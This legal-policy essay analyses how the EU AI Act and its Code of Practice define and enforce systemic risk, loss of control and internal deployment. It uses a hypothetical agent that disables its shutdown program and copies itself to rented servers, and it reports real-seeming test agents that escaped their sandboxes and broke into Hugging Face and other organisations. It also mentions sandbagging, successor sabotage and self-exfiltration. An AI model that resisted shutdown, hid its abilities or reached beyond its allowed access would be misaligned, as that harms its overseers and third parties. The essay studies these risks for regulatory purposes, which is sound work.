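Now suppose the company never sells the model and gives it only to its own staff. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act applies. Developers commonly use new models themselves before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that the best internal models are about two months ahead of the public ones. A company may also use its most capable models to help develop their successors. Some researchers fear that this could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results.

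The wording of the articles favours the company. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", and putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, the same article mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

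Pistillo considers two ways around this. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly, to include making a model available for use in the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, because they list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But he acknowledges that people do not normally call it marketing a product when a company uses its own tool, and that this reading would erase most of the difference between the two terms.

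He finds the other route more persuasive. A model can do little by itself, so staff who want it to write code or run experiments have to build it into a system with tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The agent in the example is such a system. If the company's engineers in Paris used it for their daily work, the duties in Article 55 would apply even though the company had sold nothing.

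The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines includes the same exception. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which appears to cancel the exception for such models.

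"Always" is less decisive than it looks, however. A model can have systemic risk in the legal sense only if it is a general-purpose model, and Article 3(63) removes research models from that category altogether. The result therefore depends on what the staff do with the agent:

- If it helps to run a service that the company sells in Europe, the text is met.
- If it only helps researchers to design the next model, the text is unclear.
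- If the staff and servers are all in California and nothing the agent produces reaches the EU, the text most likely fails.

On the middle case, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a safety lab's summary of this analysis, argues that the research exception in Article 2(6) is narrow because it covers only models that a company develops and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research, and work on a future product is not purely scientific. This argument works well for Article 2(6) but less well for Article 3(63), where the words "research, development or prototyping" have no such qualification. A company could also argue that a model it never intends to sell is always in the period before sale. Its opponents could reply that a model with no planned sale has no such period, and so falls outside the exception.

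A California law, Senate Bill 53, avoids the problem by explicitly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their most capable models. The EU's reliance on market law cannot fully explain the difference. The AI Act already covers a company's use of its own AI systems, under the same treaty article, so the negotiators could have written "putting into service" for models as well. They may have left it out deliberately, to protect research, but the contradictory sentences of recital 97 suggest that they more likely ran out of time.

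### Less computation, and a model of proteins

If the company had trained the same agent with 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, the presumption would not apply. The model could still belong in the strict tier, because Article 51 covers any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, however much computation went into it. The company would then still have to notify the Commission, but it could say in good faith that it saw no match, since the article refers only to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" and does not specify a score.

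The Commission can also place a model in the tier on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Recital 111 lists what it should consider, including the number of users and two factors directly relevant to loss of control, the model's autonomy and its access to tools. The Commission has accepted that smaller models may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it work in steps and use tools. So the scenario could meet the legal definition, but only if the company volunteers or the Commission acts before the escape. Otherwise the company would have only the ordinary documentation duties for general-purpose models.

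The Commission may designate a model because its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are not. On the strict reading of "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(65), such a model could not pose any systemic risk, yet its provider would still have to look for such risks. This is another reason to prefer the looser reading.

The Commission cannot use this power for a model that is not general-purpose, however dangerous it is. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The developer offers the two larger versions only through its own service,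 with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing a pathogen and turning it into a weapon. They based this on the model's documentation, not on measurements, and they cite other researchers who think that current tools of this kind are unlikely to contribute much to real attacks. But Article 55 mostly imposes a duty to test models, and justifying that duty takes less evidence than showing that a model has helped a terrorist.

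Recitals 98 and 99 suggest different answers to whether ESM3 is general-purpose. ESM3 has more than the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98, but recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as the typical case. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are closer to recital 99. Their rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 passes the first part with about 10^24 operations and fails the second, unless a string of amino acids counts as language. The guidelines also exclude models built only to simulate physical systems. They do not bind the courts, and they call for a case-by-case assessment, but for now ESM3 probably does not meet the first element of the legal definition, that the model be general-purpose.

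The lawmakers seem to have had biology in mind. Annex XIII, which contains the criteria for the Commission's designations, gives biological sequences as an example of what a model may take in or produce, and recital 110 mentions lower barriers to developing biological weapons. They were probably thinking of chatbots that could also handle such sequences. FLI's 2022 definition, which would have covered a program that recognised both potholes and skin cancer, would have been much easier to apply to ESM3. Focusing on models that can do almost anything made the law simpler but excluded some narrow, dangerous models.

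Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies. Without a new law, the Commission could interpret "generality" more widely and designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines to include models that do many things within one field. Parliament and the Council could amend Article 51 so that a model need not be general-purpose to have systemic risk, which would be the most reliable remedy but also the slowest. The EU could also control such models through its rules on exports or biotechnology. This may be the most sensible option, because biosecurity specialists would then decide which proteins matter.

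### Interactions between models

The ESM3 case supports part of a broader criticism. Hacker and colleagues consider the Act's definition too narrow because it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of single frontier models, whereas research on finance concentrates on how institutions affect one another. They distinguish four levels at which AI could cause a systemic failure:

1. Many businesses depend on one model, and it fails.
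2. Several models fail together, perhaps because their developers used similar data.
3. A model and a large online platform reinforce each other's effects, as when a recommendation system learns to promote whatever keeps people watching.
4. Public bodies or banks build models into their decisions, as when police forces allocate patrols using biased records.

Loss of control could also come from interactions between AI agents. Suppose one company's agent keeps a network running by restarting any program that stops, and another company's agent is a program on that network. Whenever engineers shut down the second agent, the first restarts it. Neither agent resists being shut down, and each could pass its developer's tests, but together they are difficult to stop.

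Article 3(65) does not clearly exclude this. It refers to models in the plural, and recital 110 mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use" and chain reactions. Article 55 is the bigger problem. It gives each provider duties for its own model, so nobody has to test the combination, and neither company may know that the other's agent is there. The ESRB, which monitors the EU's financial system, reached a similar conclusion about cyberattacks in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026). It considered defensive efforts by single entities insufficient and called for coordination among AI providers, software companies, banks and authorities.

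The comparison with finance has become a weaker argument about what the law means. According to Palumbo's *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, the EU's court rejected it in Amazon's 2025 case against the Commission over the Digital Services Act, and treated systemic risks as large-scale risks to society. The AI Act has its own definition, so the judgment does not settle how to read Article 3(65), but it makes a court less likely to import requirements from banking. Hacker and colleagues can still argue that the law should deal with interactions. They also object that an ordinary model can do as much damage through manipulation or discrimination as a frontier one.

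That objection is convincing for discrimination and for models like ESM3. It is less convincing for loss of control by a single model, because a model needs considerable ability to evade its developers, so the most advanced models are a reasonable place to look first.

### An uncertain category

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, thinks the main problem is vagueness. He argues that lawmakers did not know what general-purpose models might do, used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their ignorance, and made the uncertainty permanent by writing the term into the law. Providers then have to decide what the term contains, so companies largely define the risks for which the law holds them responsible. Carey adds that this may look like action even though it remains unsettled which risks exist and how far they extend.

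The example partly supports his view. Two of the four phrases in Article 3(65) could not be clearly applied to it without consulting a recital, and the company itself would be the first to judge whether each of the four applied. An engineer who noticed the model resisting shutdown could not tell from the Act whether this was a serious warning or a minor defect.

But much of the uncertainty comes from the technology. If lawmakers had written a fixed list of dangers in 2023, as the Commission had done with high-risk uses in 2021, companies would have had more certainty, but the list would soon have gone out of date. Carey accepts that general-purpose AI needs regulation and objects mainly to the concept. The lack of any standard for how much risk is acceptable may deserve more criticism. Lawmakers could have set one without knowing every danger in advance.

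He also objects to the Act's distinction between a model and a system. Companies have to look for systemic risk in the model, but the harm usually comes from a system, such as an agent with passwords and a budget. He argues that a system may escape meaningful oversight if its use is not on the high-risk list. This is only partly right, because recitals 97 and 114 also apply the provider's duties to a model inside a system or product, and under recital 110 providers should consider autonomy and tools. The gap concerns customers. A firm that bought the model and gave it access to the firm's payment system would have no duty under Article 55, although that decision might have allowed the model to rent servers.

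Vague terms also have a political advantage, because they can cover risks that nobody would have voted for by name. An article on preventing human extinction would have needed the support of governments that opposed any strict tier, and of members of Parliament whose allies in civil society called the danger baseless. "Safety" and "the society as a whole" were far easier to accept, and they still cover extinction. They also let people with a clear idea of the risks supply the detail later. Carey cites a taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues of systemic risks under the Act, which he summarises as thirteen potential causes and fifty supporting factors. Its lead author, Risto Uuk, had argued FLI's case since 2021.

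The argument works better for extinction than for loss of control. Parliament voted for corrigibility in June 2023, and the lawmakers who adopted the Act explicitly accepted the danger of self-replicating models in a recital, though the recital creates no duty.

Democratic control is weaker when officials and companies decide what a law covers. Hacker and colleagues cite Palumbo's constitutional objection that a term this vague delegates political discretion without making clear how much, or to whom. Advocates of strict rules have a practical reason to share his concern. If officials can interpret "systemic risk" to include a risk without a vote, later officials can exclude it in the same way, for instance by strictly interpreting "specific to the high-impact capabilities". An article that named loss of control would have been harder to pass in 2023, but Parliament and the Council would have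 had to vote again to remove it.

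## The Code of Practice: which systemic risks companies must assess

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but none of its articles lists those risks. Lawmakers left the detail to a Code of Practice, which outside experts wrote and which companies may sign to show that they meet their duties. "Systemic risk" therefore got most of its practical meaning from the Code.

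### The drafters

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to draft the Code. According to the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it chose them for expertise and independence, which ruled out financial interests, and for gender and geographic balance. Four of them wrote the rules on transparency and copyright, and the other nine, in three working groups, wrote the rules on systemic risk.

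According to the European Commission's announcement *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the drafting process involved around 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments. They sent 427 responses to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Participants could object to the text, but the chairs decided what went into it.

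Several of the nine had already worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, had signed the 2023 warning about extinction from AI. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was lead author on the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation that suggested a computing threshold. Nitarshan Rajkumar had co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute and Alexander Zacherl had joined it very early, according to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*. Others had different backgrounds, such as Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

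People who shared FLI's main concern now directly helped write the text, which FLI never did as a lobbyist. But the same nine people put discrimination on the required list in their first draft, so their backgrounds alone can't explain why they later removed it.

### Two studies led by FLI's Risto Uuk

While the chairs were drafting, Risto Uuk of FLI led two studies on systemic risk. One was the taxonomy that Carey cites. Uuk and colleagues started with 1,781 documents, selected 86 papers and sorted the dangers described there into 13 categories, with 50 factors that might contribute to them. The categories include environmental harm, structural discrimination and governance failures as well as loss of control. A literature review shows what researchers have written about, which is a poor guide to how likely or severe each danger is. Still, the breadth of the published list suggests that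 FLI did not want "systemic risk" to mean only catastrophe.

For the other study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and a different group of colleagues surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that might reduce systemic risks. The experts' fields ranged from AI safety and weapons to democracy and discrimination. The researchers picked out eight priority measures based on how often experts put a measure among their ten favourites and how strongly they agreed that it would work across four kinds of risk. Between 62 and 87 per cent of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective.

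That result suited FLI, which had asked in 2022 for an outside check before sale. But it is only an opinion about measures that few companies had tried. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who co-wrote the survey, was also a vice-chair for the Code, though he worked on transparency and copyright, not on the list of risks.

The chairs published the first list of risks a few weeks before the two studies appeared, so neither study is likely to have shaped it unless the chairs had seen earlier versions. Later drafts made outside assessment before release a firmer requirement, but so many participants wanted this that the survey's influence is impossible to isolate.

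### From six required risks to four

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks for companies to treat as systemic: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. Companies could add others, such as major accidents or mass surveillance. The drafting chairs also asked readers what criteria to use in deciding whether a risk is systemic, even though lawmakers had adopted a definition five months earlier.

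The second draft, of December 2024, had a main list of risks and a separate list of "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights. It also changed the name of "loss of control" to "loss of human oversight". In March 2025 the chairs restored the original name because participants had found it clearer. They also cut the main list to four risks and made the automation of AI research part of loss of control. They moved discrimination to the list of additional risks, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* pointed out.

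| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Always assess | Always assess | Always assess |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Always assess | Always assess | Always assess |
| Loss of control | Always assess | Always assess | Always assess |
| Manipulation | Always assess, with disinformation | Always assess | Always assess |
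| Automated AI research | Always assess, as a separate risk | Part of loss of control | Possible cause of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Always assess, if illegal and large-scale | Assess if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Always consider; assess fully if it meets the legal definition |
| Privacy, major accidents | Company may add them | Same as discrimination | Same as discrimination |

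The March draft included the stability of the financial system, where the idea of systemic risk began, in its secondary list of risks. The final text mentions only "economic security".

The lesser list became commonly known as "optional", which is slightly too strong. Under the third draft, a company had to assess a risk outside the main four if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the company itself would judge whether both conditions applied, and the list's heading, "other types of risks for potential consideration", gave it little reason to investigate thoroughly.

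### The objections of March and April 2025

The most detailed criticism came a week after the draft, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which defends civil liberties online. CDT argued that the chairs had applied the same test twice. The Act already uses capabilities to decide which models belong in the strict tier, and the chairs then checked whether each risk also came from those capabilities. A biased model with a hundred million users would do far more harm than one with a thousand, but under this approach its bias would count only if it came from the capabilities that put the model in the strict tier.

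CDT also argued that some threats to rights would pass the chairs' test. It cited research on African American English, which found that larger models could understand the dialect better and yet be more prejudiced against it. This was good evidence because the harm grows with the size of the model. But it doesn't help with every right on the list, because a fairly small model can also repeat someone's phone number.

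The chairs had said that other laws would deal with the remaining risks. CDT went through those laws and found gaps in all of them:

- The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply if a customer builds the model into a product that is not high-risk. A general chatbot that gives worse advice to people who write in a dialect might be an example.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from the largest platforms and search engines.
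- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it requires no assessment of fundamental rights.
- EU data protection law may apply to a model, but regulators decide this case by case.

This is CDT's most persuasive point. It resembles the argument FLI and the rights groups made together to Parliament in 2022, that customers cannot repair a fault in someone else's model. CDT added that the draft gave those customers little of the information they would need to try.

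The change mattered in practice because the draft required a company to describe a level of risk it would consider unacceptable for each of the four main risks, but not for discrimination or privacy. Outside assessors had to check only the risks that the company had selected, so they could not be expected to notice what it had left out. CDT was wrong to say that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether, because the environment was on the lesser list.

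The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a member of three of the four working groups, made a similar complaint.

On 25 March eight of the people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work, Carme Artigas, who had represented the Spanish presidency, and members of four political groups. They said they had never intended to make assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary. Like CDT, they accused the chairs of confusing the test for classifying a model with the list of risks its provider must then assess. They also cited court rulings that the essential rules on a subject belong in the legislation itself, and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

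The negotiators are a good source on what they meant, since Artigas's presidency had circulated an early version of the definition in November 2023. Their reading of the adopted text is less certain, because the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" appears in the definition of systemic risk as well as, in effect, in the rule for classifying models. The negotiators could point out that the same definition names fundamental rights and that recital 110 mentions discrimination and privacy. The chairs could answer that those words describe what a systemic risk might damage, but that the risk must still come from high-impact capabilities. Both readings are possible, and neither side had a court judgment to cite.

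A joint letter to Virkkunen followed, *Civil society's urgent warning*, which also objected to the treatment of images of child sexual abuse and of intimate images shared without consent. Its signatories included CDT's European office, the free speech group ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights. They answered three arguments for the draft:

- The draft followed safety frameworks that many companies already used, which would make compliance easy. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights and child abuse material in any meaningful way.
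- Harm to rights arises more clearly in finished products than in models. They replied that the Act requires model providers to deal with systemic risks whatever duties others may have, and that the way a company trains a model affects the result.
- Systemic risks must come from high-impact capabilities. Here they relied on the lawmakers' letter.

The reply about company frameworks is the most interesting because it concerns where the four risks came from. If the chairs started from existing company practice, the Code would tend to reproduce the risks companies had already chosen to worry about. The letter's signatories suspected that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to keep the Code short so that more companies would sign it. This is plausible because the Code is voluntary, but the letter contains no direct evidence of it.

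The old alliance did not split into clear sides over this letter. The Future Society, which had signed the 2022 letter with FLI, also signed this one, as did Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy. FLI did not sign. That proves little, since organisations miss such letters for many reasons, but FLI had signed the rights groups' statement in 2021, when the subject was much further from its own work.

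Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* shows that the four risks also had critics on another side. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, had disliked the choice of main risks since the first draft. It thought this choice would keep smaller companies and researchers from developing the technology, and it wanted companies to be free to focus on more immediate concerns.

### The drafters' reasons

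In notes on the third draft, the chairs said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They stressed that they considered some of the omitted risks serious but had found them "better addressed" through other laws. In a July statement that appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk. They had assumed throughout that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow their chapter, and they urged the Commission to say that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

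Their approach has a practical logic. If hundreds of models discriminate in much the same way, a rule for a dozen companies would not address most of it, and a law on hiring or lending would work better. Very few models can do serious harm by escaping their developers' control, so such a rule might be enough for that danger. The weakness is that those dozen companies supply the models behind many other products, and Article 3(65) also refers to a model's reach.

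The strict reading also poses a problem for people worried about catastrophe, because a risk can drop out of the definition once cheaper models share it. The chairs avoided this for their four risks by requiring companies to assess them in every case. Companies therefore had to assess loss of control even if it fell outside the definition, but had to assess discrimination only when it met the definition.

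### What the final text restored

The Commission published the final Code in July 2025, about two months late. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues kept the four risks but changed what companies must do about the others. A company must now list possible systemic risks of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, free expression, democratic processes and child abuse material. It then has to analyse each risk, decide which are systemic, and describe how it did so in a report to the AI Office.

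The critics therefore won back a requirement that companies at least consider risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They did not restore the first draft's approach, which treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk without further argument. The final text still makes being specific to high-impact capabilities an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk. A company that considers discrimination, concludes that weaker models discriminate just as much, and stops there has arguably followed the Code, though the AI Office can at least question its report.

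The four risks that every company must assess are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model making it much easier for someone to develop a weapon;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

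The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. The March draft also mentioned large-scale threats to safety or security that might result. The final version leaves out these consequences, so a company can't dismiss the risk by arguing that a model nobody can shut down probably wouldn't cause large-scale harm.

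None of the four definitions mentions extinction. The Act's definition also does not cover whether humanity could recover from a harm. Samwald and colleagues fill this gap in the final text by listing "permanently irreversible" changes among the features that make a risk more likely to be systemic. Existential risk differs from other catastrophes in being irreversible and in falling on humanity as a whole, and the final text still lacks the second feature.

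Parliament's dropped corrigibility requirement also returned in a weaker form. Parliament's 2023 text would have required companies to build models that could be corrected, whereas the Code requires them to look for resistance to changes in a model's goals.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

A company that signs the Code must write a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will manage systemic risks. Before it puts a model on the market, it must complete a four-step cycle. The agent that disabled its own shutdown program and copied itself to rented servers is a useful test case for this process.

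The company begins by identifying risks. Loss of control is always included, but the company must write scenarios, and the escape would be an obvious one. For other risks, it must consider near misses as well as serious incidents. This partly repairs a defect in the Act, under which a company need not report an escape until it has done serious damage. A separate reporting rule goes further and gives a company five days to tell the AI Office once it learns that a model has copied its own weights out of secure storage.

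The company then analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how the harm might come about, and estimating its probability and severity. The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. Testers must also try to draw out everything the model can do, since a model that hides its abilities would otherwise seem safer than it is. After release, the company must normally give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate if they publish unfavourable findings.

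A company's estimate of a risk can be quite rough. The company may give a probability and a sum in euros, but it may instead just call the risk "moderate". It then doesn't have to say whether its worst outcome is a burnt-out data centre or human extinction, so the Code does little to make companies account for how much worse the largest harms are.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four main risks, it must define measurable tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. In the third draft's example for loss of control, a model that sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data would have reached an unacceptable tier. The company must also leave a safety margin for flaws in its tests and for safeguards that the model or its users might get around.

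Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is the most important step, and the one the Code leaves most to companies. Each company chooses its own risk tiers and its own criteria for acceptable risk, then justifies them to the AI Office. The drafters left this open because there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to escaping control. As a result, two companies could find the same behaviour in their models and reach opposite conclusions about its risk, while both complying with the Code.

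If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and repeat the cycle. It may need to withhold the model, limit it to vetted users, monitor its outputs or retrain it. Until the risk is acceptable, the company may not continue developing, selling or using the model. The limits on development and use matter because the Act is unclear about models that a company keeps for itself. The Code can't fully resolve this, since it applies only to models that the Act already covers. In March the chairs had asked companies only to consider telling the AI Office about powerful models in significant internal use that they did not intend to sell in the EU.

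The Code is also clearer than the Act about who might steal a model. Its definition of insider threats covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that copy themselves out of the company's systems. A company must set a security goal that takes these threats into account, unless its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

### The companies' frameworks

Companies wrote safety frameworks before the EU asked for them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first ones to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. METR also found that every framework in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds, which resemble the tiers in the Code. The EU therefore took the method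 mostly from companies, as the chairs' critics had suspected.

When the Code came out, no company's framework covered all four risks on the Code's list, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), which named gaps at Anthropic and Meta. If frameworks later included all four under the EU's names, the Code would be a likely reason.

OpenAI is the clearest case. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most serious risks. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These are the Code's four categories in almost the same words, and the document serves as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires.

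OpenAI also uses the same document to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. It presents the document as a way to manage "catastrophic risks" for California and "systemic risks" for the EU. The two laws define these terms differently, but OpenAI evidently found that one set of procedures could cover both. Advocates who accepted the EU's milder term in 2023 could take some comfort that it did not lead OpenAI to write a separate, milder plan.

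It is less clear whether the new vocabulary changed what OpenAI does. When OpenAI announced the document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new text applied relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the relationship the same way. A company, like an advocacy group, can use one language for its own work and another for regulators. The best evidence of a change would be tests for manipulation that OpenAI would not otherwise have run, or a release that it delayed because of those tests.

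METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, so it is not further evidence of company practice. It presents two versions side by side, one from August 2025 and one from November. METR drew mainly on the Code and repeated its definition of loss of control word for word. The November version adds material from the California law and a section on the risks of internal use. METR also warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

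The template is still useful because it shows what a measurable tier might look like. For cyber offence, METR proposed a tier that a model reaches when it succeeds half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. A regulator could check whether a model had reached that tier, whereas a label like "moderate risk" gives it almost nothing to check.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) judges the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI against the Code's rules on identifying risks. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States, but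 that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who could stop a release.

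## Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a parliamentary hearing in May 2026 about Mythos, a model Anthropic had not released to the general public. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told members that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August. Until then, she could only hope the company would keep to the Code of Practice it had signed.

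### Powers and staff

高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists the Commission's new powers by article:

- to request documents and information from a provider (Article 91);
- to evaluate a model and, where necessary, obtain access to it (Article 92);
- to order corrective measures (Article 93);
- to impose fines (Article 101).

Corrective measures can include restricting a model's availability in the EU, withdrawing it or recalling it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of 20 billion euros could owe up to 600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request for information (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The other powers would be hard to use without this one, since a company normally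 knows far more about its model than officials do.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the Code's four main risks and adds threats to fundamental rights, which the Code's drafters had removed from their compulsory list. A press notice does not change anyone's duties, but this one shows that the Commission still wanted to present the strict tier as protecting rights too. It also mentions AI "acting outside human control", which is plainer than anything in the Act's articles.

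The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Its AI safety team had 38 people and its regulation and compliance team had 34. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes the extra staff as if they were about to start work, but Soares is more specific about the budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, thought only about 35 people worked on enforcement. She wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

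The Commission also faced pressure from Washington. When it announced a fine of 890 million euros for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Most developers in the strict tier are also American, so any large fine under the AI Act could lead to a similar dispute.

### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began, to more than 30 providers according to Agence Europe. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on their duties under Article 55. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. He had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, and took the requests as a sign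 that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

The questions covered how providers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

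Independent testing had been one of FLI's main demands since 2022, although it had wanted an outside body to be able to block a release. In August the Commission only asked companies what they already did. Risto Uuk called the requests "a necessary first step" but said they were not enough by themselves to enforce the Act.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from its test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were apparently looking for information to help them in the test. Like the imagined agent that copied itself onto rented servers, they did this without anyone at the company intending it. Days later Anthropic said its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests, and in September Google reported a similar incident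 with its Gemini model.

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the incidents. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before the incidents became public. Both accounts may be true, since Benifei sits in Parliament and the officials did not say how much earlier they were told. His criticism is partly justified either way, because the Commission depended on what the companies chose to tell it.

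The break-in was relevant to at least three of the duties in Article 55: to mitigate systemic risks, to secure the model and its infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that companies that follow the Code must report a cybersecurity breach within five days, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen.

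### Whether the Act covered the models

OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a comment for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and he reads the reporting duty as applying only to models already on the market.

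The Commission takes a wider view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports its position that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He attributed this to the Act being product legislation.

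The Commission's reading makes good sense for a model that a company goes on to sell, because a proper risk assessment has to start before release. It is weaker for a model that never goes on sale, since going on sale is what normally brings the law into play. But the Commission may have a narrower argument. The agents ran on two models, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies one of them as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was selling Sol in the EU at the time, it already had duties for Sol under Article 55. The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI had considered what Sol might do alongside an unreleased model.

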